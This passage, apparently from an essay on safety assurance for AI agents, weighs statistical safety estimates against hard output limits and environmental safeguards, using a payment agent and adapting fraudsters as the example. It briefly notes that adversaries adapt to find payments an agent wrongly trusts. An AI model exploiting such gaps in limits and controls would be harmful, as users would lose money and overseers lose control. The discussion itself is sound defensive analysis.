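The assumption can fail because of the system's own success. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to the cars, which would make an earlier safety record too optimistic. Fraudsters have a stronger reason to adapt than drivers do, because they can earn money by finding payments an agent wrongly trusts.

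Statistical evidence can also be easy to overstate. The same paper suggests that after a million miles without intervention, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the 3/p rule, those miles show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million miles.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Output limits work well alongside a statistical estimate because they still apply if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the company has good evidence that at most one payment in 1,000 funds a fraud. With a limit of £100 per payment, it can expect to lose no more than £1,000 to fraud in 10,000 payments. If criminals then find a trick that works every time, the estimate no longer holds, but each user still loses at most £300 a day.

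However, the company has to set the limits at the right scale. If it runs 10,000 agents and the trick works on all of them, users could lose a total of £3 million in a day. A second limit on the whole service would reduce this loss, for example by pausing payments to any account that suddenly receives money from hundreds of agents, but it would also delay payments to an honest hotel during a busy festival.

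Gumbau Mezquita lists other restrictions and the drawback of each. An agent that must prove each action safe cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. One that plans only a few steps ahead misses longer-term consequences, and one without access to outside networks can do much less for its user.

Some restrictions give up less because they change the environment instead of the agent. The bank could hold each deposit for two days and release it only after the user confirms that the plumber has arrived. The guard still couldn't recognise a thief, but the thief usually wouldn't get the £80. The company would then need to model the bank's rules for holding and returning money, which it can read, agree by contract and test. It would still have to assume that users won't confirm a visit that never happened, though a thief could try to persuade them to.
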